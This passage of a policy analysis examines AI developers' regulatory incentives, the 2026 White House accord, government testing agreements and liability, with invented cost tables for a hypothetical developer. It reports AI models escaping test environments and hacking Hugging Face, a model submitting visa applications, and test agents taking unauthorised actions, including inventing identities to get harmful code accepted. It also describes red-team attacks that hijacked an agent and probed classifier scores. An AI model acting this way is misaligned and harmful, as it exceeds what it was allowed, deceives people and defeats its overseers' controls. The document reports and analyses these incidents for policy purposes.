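OpenAI's position had begun to shift before the FRONTIER Act appeared. After Newsom signed SB 53, the company supported laws in New York and Illinois with stronger requirements. On 2 June 2026 it published a blueprint for a federal framework. Khan (2026), of the Institute for Security and Technology, points out that the timing was convenient. The White House had issued its executive order on advanced AI the day before, and in the same week OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders and the Obernolte–Trahan draft came out. OpenAI called its approach "reverse federalism", meaning that states would pass compatible laws and Congress would later turn them into a national standard.

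In late July two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents within days. None of these incidents triggered SB 53's reporting rules, and the public learned of the hack because OpenAI chose to disclose it.

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by extending it to models still in training or evaluation, and by requiring developers to monitor those models for behaviour that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The Next Web described OpenAI as the first major AI company to call for changes to the law. The legislative session was in its last days, so the amendments had little time to pass.

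On 9 September OpenAI went further in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), calling for mandatory national regulation based on what models can do and urging Congress to act before it adjourned. It argued that the rules should include common requirements for testing and independent assessment, and clear duties to report incidents. It also endorsed four California bills, including SB 813 and AB 1405. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not supported some of them before and attributed the change to a recent jump in capabilities.

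This was a large change from the 2025 letter, in which OpenAI wanted a federal testing agreement to excuse it from state law. It now supported state law as a way to get a federal law. But Lehane still preferred that the federal government require technical assessments, because it could set consistent standards for assessors' qualifications, security and access to sensitive information.

The September endorsements are weaker evidence than they look because all four bills had already passed the legislature, and Newsom signed two of them, SB 813 and AB 1405, on the day OpenAI published its post. Support can still matter at that stage, because Newsom had previously vetoed a frontier AI bill, but it carries less risk than support before a close vote. OpenAI did not name a federal bill it would back. It said only that it expected to support legislation that materially raised the safety bar, which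 left it free to decide later which bills met that standard.

### The White House accord

Three weeks later the largest developers signed an agreement of a different kind. The White House accord of 29 September 2026 runs to one page and contains four commitments, which the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes at length. Each company will:

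- run internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and that keep them from hacking into other systems;
- give an internal team the job of making sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
- bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess the controls;
- have an independent committee of its board oversee the work and receive the reports.

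President Trump signed the accord with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also signed, as did Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) noted in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already taking some of its steps or had previously promised to.

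Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was the accord's main architect, according to the press reports collected in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). The idea came from a conversation with Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, at a state dinner the week before. Zuckerberg circulated a draft, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped gather support. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the others agreed to the accord. Neither company signed it, though both had joined the 2023 commitments.

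The accord set no penalties or dates. The administration then created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. In October it told developers to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). A State Department spokesman said that an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reported that this incident prompted the task force's first action.

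In December the companies and the task force agreed on deadlines. By the end of the month, each company is to hire its auditor, form its internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The auditors will therefore be hired up to a month before there are standards they could judge a company against. The accord remained nonbinding, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

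### Did the companies want to prevent a law?

The accord looks in several respects like an attempt to forestall legislation. Companies wrote the text themselves when legislators had bills ready, and they promised measures that resemble parts of the FRONTIER Act without its fines or its power to suspend a model. Less than two weeks after members of both parties had pressed House leaders to act, Zuckerberg developed the idea with the Speaker, who has more influence than anyone else over which bills reach the House floor.

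The accord also cost Alder little, because it mostly describes what Alder already does. If the accord costs Alder 1 and a law would cost it 100, signing is worthwhile even if it lowers the chance of the law by only two percentage points.

But the bills had stalled before anyone drafted the accord, so the accord can't explain the delay. The White House didn't pose much threat of regulation either. On the day he signed, Trump promised never to stifle the technology. If the signatories feared a law, it was more likely one from a future Congress. Midterm elections were five weeks away, and a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken that month found that 73 per cent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

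Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was a start and not the only thing the industry would ever do. His statement is consistent with either an attempt to forestall law or a real first step. The later deadlines are weak evidence against forestalling. Companies that wanted only a signing ceremony would have preferred to leave the dates open, but the companies can miss these deadlines without legal consequences.

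A wish to forestall legislation explains OpenAI's conduct much less well. OpenAI asked a state to extend an existing law to models still in training, which a company trying to keep legislators away wouldn't usually do. Its opposition to the 2024 bill and its 2025 letter do fit an attempt to avoid or weaken state law, so its aims may have changed along with its expectations.

### Why a company might ask for regulation

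A company that would prefer no law may still ask for one if it expects something worse. Suppose that five states are about to regulate Alder, and that complying with one state law costs 30. Alder's total cost depends on how the laws fit together:

| Outcome | Calculation | Cost to Alder |
|---|---|---|
| Five state laws that match | 30 for the first, 5 for each of the others | 50 |
| One stricter federal law that displaces the state laws | 60 | 60 |
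| Five state laws that differ | 5 × 30 | 150 |
| The federal law on top of five differing state laws | 60 + 150 | 210 |

With these invented figures, Alder would campaign for the federal law if it displaced the state laws and against it if it did not. Alder would also support individual states that copied one another's laws. A company can therefore ask for regulation and want the bill to pass while trying to keep its total burden down.

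Much of OpenAI's record fits this account. In 2025 it complained about a patchwork of state laws, and reverse federalism is a plan for making those laws match. It has also been selective about which state proposals it responds to. The Next Web noted that the company had been silent on a proposal by Florida's attorney general for criminal sanctions, including a power to suspend an AI company's operations there. Leading the Future, a political fund that Brockman supports with personal money, campaigns against state AI rules. OpenAI was supporting state bills at the same time, so the fund's aims are only indirect evidence of the company's.

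Other facts fit less well with the idea that OpenAI was seeking preemption. In September Lehane did not ask Congress to displace state laws, and wrote that harmonising them should not freeze requirements. OpenAI urged states to keep acting until Congress did. If preemption had been its main goal, OpenAI could have endorsed the FRONTIER Act, which already contained a preemption clause.

A company also risks little by asking for a law that nobody expects soon. Congress was deadlocked in August, and The Next Web reported that Lehane expected national legislation only in the first part of 2027, after a new Congress took office. In the meantime, a general call for rules could earn goodwill. OpenAI would give stronger evidence of its intentions by endorsing a particular federal bill while its passage was uncertain, especially a bill that left state laws in place.

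Companies may also welcome rules they already meet, because rivals would have to catch up. The Next Web argued that every item on OpenAI's September list was something a well-funded frontier developer already does.

### The effect of the hacking incidents

The July incidents are the best explanation for the content of the later proposals. OpenAI asked for SB 53 to be extended to models in training, which would address the gap that the Hugging Face hack exposed. In September it asked for a duty to notify organisations whose systems a model had broken into. The accord's first commitment mentions models that "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Newsom referred to recent incidents when he signed the auditing laws, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

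The incidents can't have started the shift, because OpenAI had published its federal blueprint and supported stronger state laws before the hack. It is hard to tell what the incidents changed. They may have convinced executives that the risks were more serious than previously thought. But they also made a strict law more likely, which would have given even a company unconcerned about the risks a reason to speak up. Hugging Face's chief executive had called on 3 August for compulsory disclosure of such hacks, so others were already asking for a rule aimed at companies like OpenAI when it made its request.

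### How much was sincere?

The best evidence that the companies' concern is sincere is that they delayed their own work, which sets back a company in a race far more than a letter or a signature does. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, one kind of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. It also halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns on 28 September, the day before the White House lunch, as Rugaber and colleagues reported.

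A cautious company also has good reason to want binding rules, because it loses ground if it slows down alone. A Google DeepMind employee told Business Insider that only the leaders are in a position to slow down, and doubted that xAI would ever do so voluntarily. The employee was one of 1,134 AI insiders who had asked Washington for a way to slow the race. On this view, a company that takes the risks seriously would call for regulation.

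A pause can also serve as publicity. Business Insider's Pranav Dixit pointed out that OpenAI could describe its unreleased models as alarmingly good at hacking and take credit for holding them back. OpenAI's earlier conduct makes its motives harder to trust. Miles Brundage, who once led policy research at OpenAI and now heads a verification institute, wrote in the Guardian that less than a year earlier some of the companies now asking for regulation had been pushing to overturn most state AI laws.

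No single motive explains how all the companies have responded. Meta refused to sign a code backed by binding law and then drafted an accord that has no law behind it, which fits a preference for commitments it can control. OpenAI signed the European code, supported laws that bind it and accepted real delays, but it has mostly favored rules that suit a large developer. For common evaluations, the specific terms each company will accept matter more than its sincerity. OpenAI asked Congress for common testing requirements on 9 September, but the accord that Brockman signed twenty days later contains none. The six companies could still give their new auditors the same protocol without action by Congress, and nothing in the accord prevents this.

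## Testing agreements with governments

A developer can earn government goodwill, the second gain in the participation condition, by letting government scientists test its models. This usually happens under a testing agreement, a voluntary contract or memorandum with a public body. The two best-known testers are CAISI, which belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the US Commerce Department, and UK AISI, a research body that the British government set up in 2023.

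### From signature to release

Suppose Alder signs an agreement with CAISI covering Heron. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the first American agreements were memoranda of understanding that gave the government access to major new models before and after release. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, notes that such memoranda are not legally binding. If Alder's agreement had similar terms, Alder could stop cooperating without breaking a contract.

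Alder then decides when to share Heron. Early access gives testers time to learn how a system works. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI studied ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user, before launch and later attacked the released version. UK AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through two product launches that summer.

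Testers need a version of Heron without the usual refusals, but they also need the full product to find out whether its safeguards work. According to *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), Anthropic gave both governments versions ranging from unprotected to fully protected, along with internal documents on how the safeguards worked and where they had failed. It also showed testers the scores from its classifiers, the separate models that screen requests and answers. A tester who sees only a refusal can't tell whether rewording the request helped, but a drop in the score from, say, 0.98 to 0.71 shows that it did.

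The tests focus on national security, including cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. They can also uncover ordinary security flaws. CAISI found two in ChatGPT Agent that at first seemed useless to an attacker because of other protections. CAISI then combined them with an attack that hijacked the agent. The combination worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites. CAISI told OpenAI immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

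Alder would see its own results, but other agencies might see them too. Experts from those agencies may take part in CAISI's evaluations, and an interagency group called the TRAINS Taskforce regularly gives feedback, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The public sees only the results that the company or the agency chooses to publish.

The government can't block Heron's release under a testing agreement or the executive order of June 2026 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). But it has other powers, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Alder can refuse to share its next model, but officials can still act on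 what they learned from Heron.

### From two agreements to five

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in August 2024 with CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute. The institute was created as a result of an executive order by President Biden. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, but the agreements continued. Under Trump, the renamed institute seemed likely to shift its focus from safety to speeding up AI, but it kept testing models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

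In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the two older agreements to match the Commerce Secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. The agreements support testing in classified facilities. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, about two a month since the first agreements, and some of the models were still unreleased. NIST announced the total but did not name the models or report their results. Neither the 2024 nor the 2026 announcement included Meta.

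### What a developer gains

Governments hold classified knowledge about weapons and foreign intelligence services that a company can't buy. Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons, on a classifier that detects attempts to misuse Claude for nuclear purposes. Anthropic now runs the classifier on Claude's conversations.

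Government testing also gives developers early warning of flaws. UK AISI's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. One attack on Anthropic's safeguards evaded detection so well that the company redesigned the system instead of patching it. These accounts come from the companies, which have an interest in making the partnerships look good, but the flaws they describe are specific and somewhat embarrassing, which makes the benefit easier to believe.

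A third gain is having a single office to deal with. In May 2026 NIST described CAISI as industry's primary point of contact in the US government for testing commercial AI. The June order reduced this gain by putting the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cyber defence agency CISA in charge of a separate testing scheme and giving NIST a consulting role. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) complained in July about an "undefined federal process" and asked Congress to consider what role CAISI should have at the centre of testing.

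Alder may also hope that officials who know its staff and have seen it fix problems will trust it more when something goes wrong. And it may hope that an agreement will count towards compliance with other rules, as OpenAI proposed to California in 2025.

### What a developer risks

Testing can delay a release. Under the June order, the government may have access to the most cyber-capable models for up to 30 days before a company gives them to other trusted partners. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for this period. If Heron would earn Alder $3 million a day, a 30-day wait would cost up to $90 million. If Alder would have spent 20 of those days on its own final checks anyway, the cost would fall to $30 million.

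The overlap between the two periods depends on when testing begins. In August, officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to their final form, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The government learns more about what the public will receive by testing a nearly finished model, but the company then has less time to fix problems before its launch date. The scheme would also restrict employees' access to the model during the review, which could slow the company's remaining work.

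Participation can also lead to more scrutiny. The Congressional Research Service expects participating companies to face more probing questions about how they built and trained their models. Skadden warns that the voluntary scheme could become the basis for more substantial federal oversight. A company that helps the government develop its testing staff and methods makes it easier for Congress to require testing later. Sharing an unreleased model also creates a security risk, even if the tester is careful.

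Test results can damage a company. In the summer of 2026, UK AISI tested the cyber capabilities of AI agents with internet access and with the developers' cyber safeguards switched off. Agents took unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that 17 of the 19 actions involved Anthropic's Mythos 5. One agent tried to slip harmful code into a real open-source project and invented identities to win the maintainer's approval. A human rejected the code, and UK AISI said the conditions did not reflect commercial use, but Anthropic still had to explain publicly why its security controls and its model had failed.

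### Goodwill and the Pentagon

Anthropic's case is the clearest test of the goodwill argument, because the company had an agreement with the government and still came into conflict with it. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply-chain risk, according to Foxxe Labs' *Anthropic Weakens Safety Commitments as Competitive Pressures Mount*.

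Testing continued despite the dispute. In May 2026 a spokesperson told Axios that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were ongoing under updated memoranda. But an agreement with CAISI was neither sufficient nor necessary for a military contract. Around the same time, the Pentagon agreed with seven other companies to use their AI on classified networks, according to an Al Jazeera report summarised by The Machine Herald (2026). The seven included Amazon, Nvidia and the start-up Reflection, although NIST had announced no testing agreement with those three.

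The case suggests that goodwill earned at one agency carries little weight at another. It doesn't prove that goodwill is worthless, because the dispute concerned what the military could do with Claude, which CAISI's tests do not address, and officials might have treated Anthropic worse without an agreement. Firms that joined the 33/50 programme later faced fewer inspections from the EPA, which both ran the programme and enforced the law. CAISI has no inspections to reduce and doesn't decide what the Pentagon buys. Alder should therefore value goodwill with an agency by what that agency can do for the company.

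### American testers before British ones

Cooperating with one government can also displease another. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a senior official told Politico the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the request covered models the two companies launched on 22 September.

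UK AISI could do little about the loss of access because it has no legal power to make companies share models and relies on their goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). By Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count, access returned in October after 17 days. American developers could again give the British government early access without coming into conflict with the Trump administration, according to The Straits Times (2026, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*). The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was "very confident" about testing the latest models but would not promise that the arrangement would last (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

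By 10 September, before the request became public, Anthropic had already declined to let UK AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release, only weeks after the institute reported on Mythos 5. The timing could suggest that Anthropic was avoiding a tester that had embarrassed it. The company had also paused some outside cyber evaluations to improve containment after the incident.

American policy is the more likely explanation. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to expand access to partners at home and abroad, and the official who spoke to Politico said the policy for every new frontier model had been to test it in the United States first. But UK AISI had been allowed to test Mythos 5, which the US government had also restricted, so the policy can't have worked the same way each time.

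Whatever the reason, a common evaluation run by UK AISI that September could not have included the newest models from two of the leading developers. Every participant would have kept its promise to the institute only until its own government asked for something else.

### Why the agreements don't produce a common evaluation

Each agreement is between the government and one developer. Even if CAISI ran the same forty-network test on Heron and a rival's model, only CAISI could compare the scores. If Alder published its score of 12 stolen files, outsiders couldn't tell whether that was low.

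Different companies' results might not be comparable even inside CAISI. Much of the value of an agreement comes from fitting the tests to the company. OpenAI built special configurations for UK AISI in response to earlier findings, and the two met roughly weekly. UK AISI attacked the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and the testing began again. Anthropic's testers tailored attacks to its defences. This is a good way to find flaws, but the final score then depends partly on how much time and help the testers had. If Alder's safeguards went through ten rounds of repair and a rival's through one, the difference between their scores would be weak evidence of which company had originally built the better system.

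Governments sometimes publish findings about particular models. UK AISI named Mythos 5 in its report on unauthorised actions, and CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that is not among its announced partners. But the public has learned about flaws in the products of CAISI's partners largely from the partners themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic published their accounts on the same day in September 2025, and each chose which findings to describe.

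### The unpublished framework

The June order's testing scheme comes closer to a shared protocol. The order directed agencies to develop a classified benchmark for the cyber capabilities of AI models and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models cross it. Developers can ask the government whether a model qualifies and then offer access to the model. In principle, every company's model faces the same test and threshold.

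The White House finished the framework for this scheme at the start of August 2026 and presented it to companies at a staff-level meeting. Participants in the process included Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia, according to the AI Now Institute. Sources told Axios that only participating companies would receive the details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). The administration had still not published the framework by 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

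Most of what is known about the framework comes from leaks. It does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" capabilities or a national security risk. Several officials from different parts of the administration would review each model. The framework applies only to closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, so even if the government published every score, a buyer could not use the scores to compare a closed model with an open one.

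There are good reasons to keep some of this secret, since published hacking tasks could end up in a model's training data and inflate its score, or give attackers ideas. But the government could keep the tasks classified and still publish the threshold, how many attempts a model gets, whether its safeguards are on and who checks the scoring. Unless those rules are published, outsiders can't tell whether two companies faced the same test. Developers also have limited ways to check, because under the order the government will share assessments with them only "as appropriate".

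The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes the related criticism that the NSA both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so no qualified outsider can catch a mistake. It proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities, and because their outside work is restricted, they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The extra step would take time and money, but it would let someone other than the NSA check that the agency applied its threshold evenly.

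| | CAISI agreements | UK AISI testing | August 2026 framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides what to test | CAISI, with other agencies taking part | UK AISI | NSA and other agencies |
| When testing takes place | Before and after release | Usually before release, sometimes after | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
| Main subject | National security capabilities and safeguards | Dangerous capabilities and safeguards | Cyber capabilities |
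| Power to stop a release | None | None | None |
| What the public can compare | Very little | Occasional published findings | Nothing so far |

### CAISI's independence

Developers and the public will trust a comparison only if they think the tester would report an unwelcome result. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press article from November, raised doubts about whether CAISI, by then renamed CAISSI, would do so. Two former officials said that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. The centre had stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

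The centre also had no permanent leader. Its director left within days of being hired in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's.

Critics fear that the administration could alter or suppress the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Others argue that closer ties to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could be true, since a better-funded centre might run more thorough tests but have less freedom to publish the results.

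A tester close to the White House may be a more useful source of goodwill for Alder, but its favourable results become less convincing to foreign governments and sceptical customers, who may suspect political influence. Alder also has to consider its own relations with the administration. A company in Anthropic's position might reasonably worry about giving a politically directed office the power to publish its score beside a rival's.

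### A first step or a substitute?

Supporters of confidential testing argue that it helps prepare for a shared protocol, because testers need practice before they can write good rules and companies are more willing to let them practise in private. OpenAI takes this view in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, where it describes its work with the two institutes as a foundation for standard practices for checking performance in a comparable way.

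Several other national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, already use Inspect, UK AISI's open-source testing software. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think it could become the industry standard with sustained government support. CAISI has asked for comments on draft best practices for automated benchmark tests (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). Common software makes common tasks and scoring easier to adopt, but doesn't guarantee them.

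Developers also have a practical reason to want more uniform testing. Lehane wrote in July that companies were submitting models before the federal framework was complete, and that the experience had shown the need for a "consistent and repeatable approach". A company that prepares separately for each agency would save staff time if the agencies agreed on one protocol. It could support a common protocol without wanting the results made public.

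The opposing view is that confidential testing gives companies most of what they want and removes their reason to go further. The Congressional Research Service observes that the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic provided no public transparency about testing and left out some frontier developers. Some critics want Congress to replace voluntary review. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have proposed mandatory evaluations run by the Energy Department, according to Roll Call (2026).

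The earlier figures for Alder show when each view is right. A published comparison brought Alder an expected $2 million from sales but cost $6 million, so it pays only if government goodwill is worth more than $4 million. Confidential testing costs $1.5 million and pays as soon as goodwill is worth more than that. The result depends on what the government asks for in return:

| Value of goodwill to Alder | If confidential testing earns it | If only publication earns it |
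|---|---|---|
| $1 million | Alder refuses both | Alder refuses both |
| $3 million | Alder accepts confidential testing | Alder refuses both |
| $6 million | Alder accepts confidential testing | Alder publishes |

When goodwill is worth $3 million, the government can get confidential testing at most, and it would get nothing if it insisted on publication. This supports the first-step view. When goodwill is worth $6 million, Alder would publish if it had to, but it earns $4.5 million by testing confidentially and only $2 million by publishing. If the government agrees to confidential testing in this case, it gets less than it could have, and confidential testing replaces a common evaluation.

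Nobody outside the companies knows how much they benefit from goodwill, and Anthropic's experience suggests the benefit may be smaller than they hoped. If so, the American government was probably right to start with confidential agreements. But those agreements were more than two years old by December 2026, and the results had become harder to see. The tools and methods had moved towards a shared protocol, but CAISI had stopped publishing and the White House was keeping its new framework private.

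CAISI could still change this without a new law. It has already renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic once. In the next round, it could ask all five partners to accept the same fixed set of tests, in addition to the work tailored to each company, and to let it publish those scores together some months after release. The delay would give developers time to repair flaws and would reduce what competitors could gain from the scores. The partners' answers would also show how much they value the government's goodwill.

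## Protection in court and evidence for the other side

Lower liability is the third gain in the participation condition. A test report can help either side in a lawsuit, depending on what the test found and what the developer did about it.

### How a court decides who is at fault

Suppose a criminal uses Heron to break into a hospital's network, and the hospital sues Alder in California. The state's frontier safety law, SB 53, would not help the hospital much. It lets the attorney general seek penalties from developers that break its rules, but it creates no new liability for harm caused by AI, according to *What They Are Saying*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office. The hospital would have to rely on much older law.

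The hospital's most likely claim is negligence, which means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. The hospital would have to show that Alder owed it a duty of care and took less care than a reasonable company would have, and that this caused the hospital's loss. A court would consider how foreseeable the break-in was, how serious it could have been and what it would have cost to prevent.

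The hospital might also claim that Heron is a defective product. This claim focuses more on the product than on the company's conduct. A product can be defective because of a manufacturing error, an unsafe design or inadequate warnings. To prove that a design is unsafe, an injured person in many states has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger.

It is unsettled whether an AI model counts as a product. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue that two of the Restatements, the American Law Institute's influential summaries of American case law, were not written with a partly autonomous system in mind. The Restatement on products covers tangible goods sold for use, and the one on physical harm covers people and companies whose own conduct creates a risk.

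In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a product liability claim proceed against Character Technologies, whose chatbot app a teenager had used before his suicide. The judge did not rule on whether the app was defective.

### When rivals take the same test

Courts often judge a company's care by comparing it with industry custom, meaning what similar companies normally do. In the best-known American case on custom, two tugs, one called the T. J. Hooper, were towing coal barges up the east coast in March 1928. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, so their crews missed the storm warnings that led other tugs to take shelter, and two barges sank.

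Only one tug line routinely supplied radio receivers, so the tugs' owners could say they had followed the custom of their trade. In 1932 a federal appeals court held them liable anyway. Judge Learned Hand wrote that common practice is usually a good guide to reasonable care, but a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device.

The Restatement takes a similar view. Following a custom is evidence of care, and departing from it in a way that increases the risk is evidence of carelessness, but neither is conclusive. Complying with a safety law also counts in a company's favour, though a court may find that a reasonable company would have done more. Breaking a safety law is more serious, because an unexcused violation can itself amount to negligence if the law was meant to prevent that kind of accident.

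A voluntary common evaluation would enter a case as evidence of industry custom. If all five developers took the test and Alder did well, Alder could tell the jury that it had met the standard of its industry. If only Alder stayed out, the hospital's lawyers could ask why. Even if only one developer took the test, its participation could be used against the others as proof that the precaution was available and affordable, as in the case of the tugs. The hospital would still have to show that the test would have found the weakness and that a reasonable developer would then have fixed it.

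A shared protocol also lets a court compare products. Suppose Heron's safeguards block 70 out of 100 requests for help with a break-in, while a rival's block 95 of the same 100. The hospital could use the rival's score as evidence that a safer design was feasible. If someone sued the rival, the rival could cite Heron's lower score in its defence. Confidential tests tailored to each company don't allow this comparison, so a developer that expects to rank near the bottom has a legal reason to prefer them.

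Business groups have noticed that voluntary standards can have this effect. When California was considering an AI standards commission in 2026, the state's Chamber of Commerce asked whether the commission's standards would be advisory or "de facto regulatory benchmarks", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). A company could face such a benchmark in court even if no regulator enforced it.

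### A warning on file

Suppose the test shows that Heron will help almost anyone break into a hospital network, Alder releases it unchanged, and a break-in follows. Alder can no longer argue that it could not have foreseen the harm. If a jury decides that Alder consciously ignored the danger, it may also award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation to punish the company.

A company's tests can be used against it in court, as Ford's were in a case over the Pinto. In 1981 a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages against Ford over a Pinto that caught fire after another car hit it from behind. Ford's crash tests had shown that the fuel system was vulnerable in such collisions, and the court noted that inexpensive changes would have made the car safer.

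The hospital could obtain Alder's test records through discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side can demand relevant documents from the other. It could ask for the test logs and for messages about whether to release Heron. It could also demand records from the outside tester.

Alder could withhold some communications with its lawyers, but not the underlying facts, and it would usually lose this protection if it shared those communications with outsiders. A common evaluation is therefore harder to keep out of court than an internal review that Alder's lawyers direct.

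Companies sometimes argue that courts should protect candid safety reviews, because otherwise nobody will conduct them. In 1992 the federal appeals court that covers California rejected this argument in a case about a cruise line's routine reviews before an accident. It reasoned that companies have other good reasons to look for hazards, including avoiding lawsuits.

Refusing to test does not guarantee protection either, because courts in negligence cases also consider what a company should have known. If a reasonable developer would have tested Heron for this danger, Alder's ignorance is a further sign of carelessness.

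### When testing lowers expected liability

Invented figures show how these effects combine. Alder's expected damages from Heron are $10 million before accounting for fault. The probability that a court would find Alder at fault is 0.6 if it had not tested Heron, 0.4 if it had a clean result, and 0.8 if it had ignored a warning. Its expected liability is therefore $6 million without a test, $4 million after a clean result, and $8 million after an ignored warning.

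If *q* is the probability that the test produces a warning, Alder's expected liability from testing, in millions of dollars, is

*(1 − q) × 4 + q × 8 = 4 + 4q.*

This is less than $6 million only if *q* is below 0.5. Testing saves Alder $1 million if the chance of a warning is one in four, but costs it an extra $1 million if the chance is three in four, even if the test itself is free. Developers that suspect their models are dangerous therefore have the most reason not to test them.

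The result changes if Alder fixes the flaw. Suppose that a repair returns the probability of fault to 0.4, and leave the expected damages at $10 million for now:

| Response to a warning | Liability plus repair after a warning | Expected cost of testing | Testing pays if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | $8 million | 4 + 4*q* | *q* is below 0.5 |
| Repair for $1 million | $5 million | 4 + *q* | Always |
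| Repair for $3 million | $7 million | 4 + 3*q* | *q* is below about 0.67 |

If the repair cost $5 million, the total after a warning would be $9 million, so a company that cared only about money would ignore the warning. But a real repair should also prevent some accidents. If it halved the expected damages to $5 million, Alder's liability would fall to $2 million and the total to $7 million, making the repair worthwhile again.

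If Alder's four rivals take the test, a court may become less forgiving of Alder for not testing. Suppose the probability of fault without a test rises from 0.6 to 0.7. Alder's expected liability without testing is then $7 million, and testing is financially worthwhile whenever *q* is below 0.75, even if Alder would ignore a warning. The legal reason to join a common evaluation therefore grows stronger as more developers join, but it is weak for the first.

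### California's shrinking shield

Legislators can strengthen this incentive with a safe harbour that reduces liability for developers that pass a test. California considered one in SB 813, the bill that eventually set criteria for independent verification organisations, but weakened that protection over 18 months.

Under the March 2025 version of California's bill SB 813, the attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models. If a model was certified when someone was injured, its developer would have had a complete defence, except against claims of intentional misconduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) called this an "immunity shield". Fathom, the organisation that sponsored the bill, hoped to become one of the certifiers.

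By May the defence had become a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). An injured person could overcome it with contrary evidence that the court accepted. This probably helped developers much less than the original defence would have, because a person suing for negligence already has to prove a lack of care.

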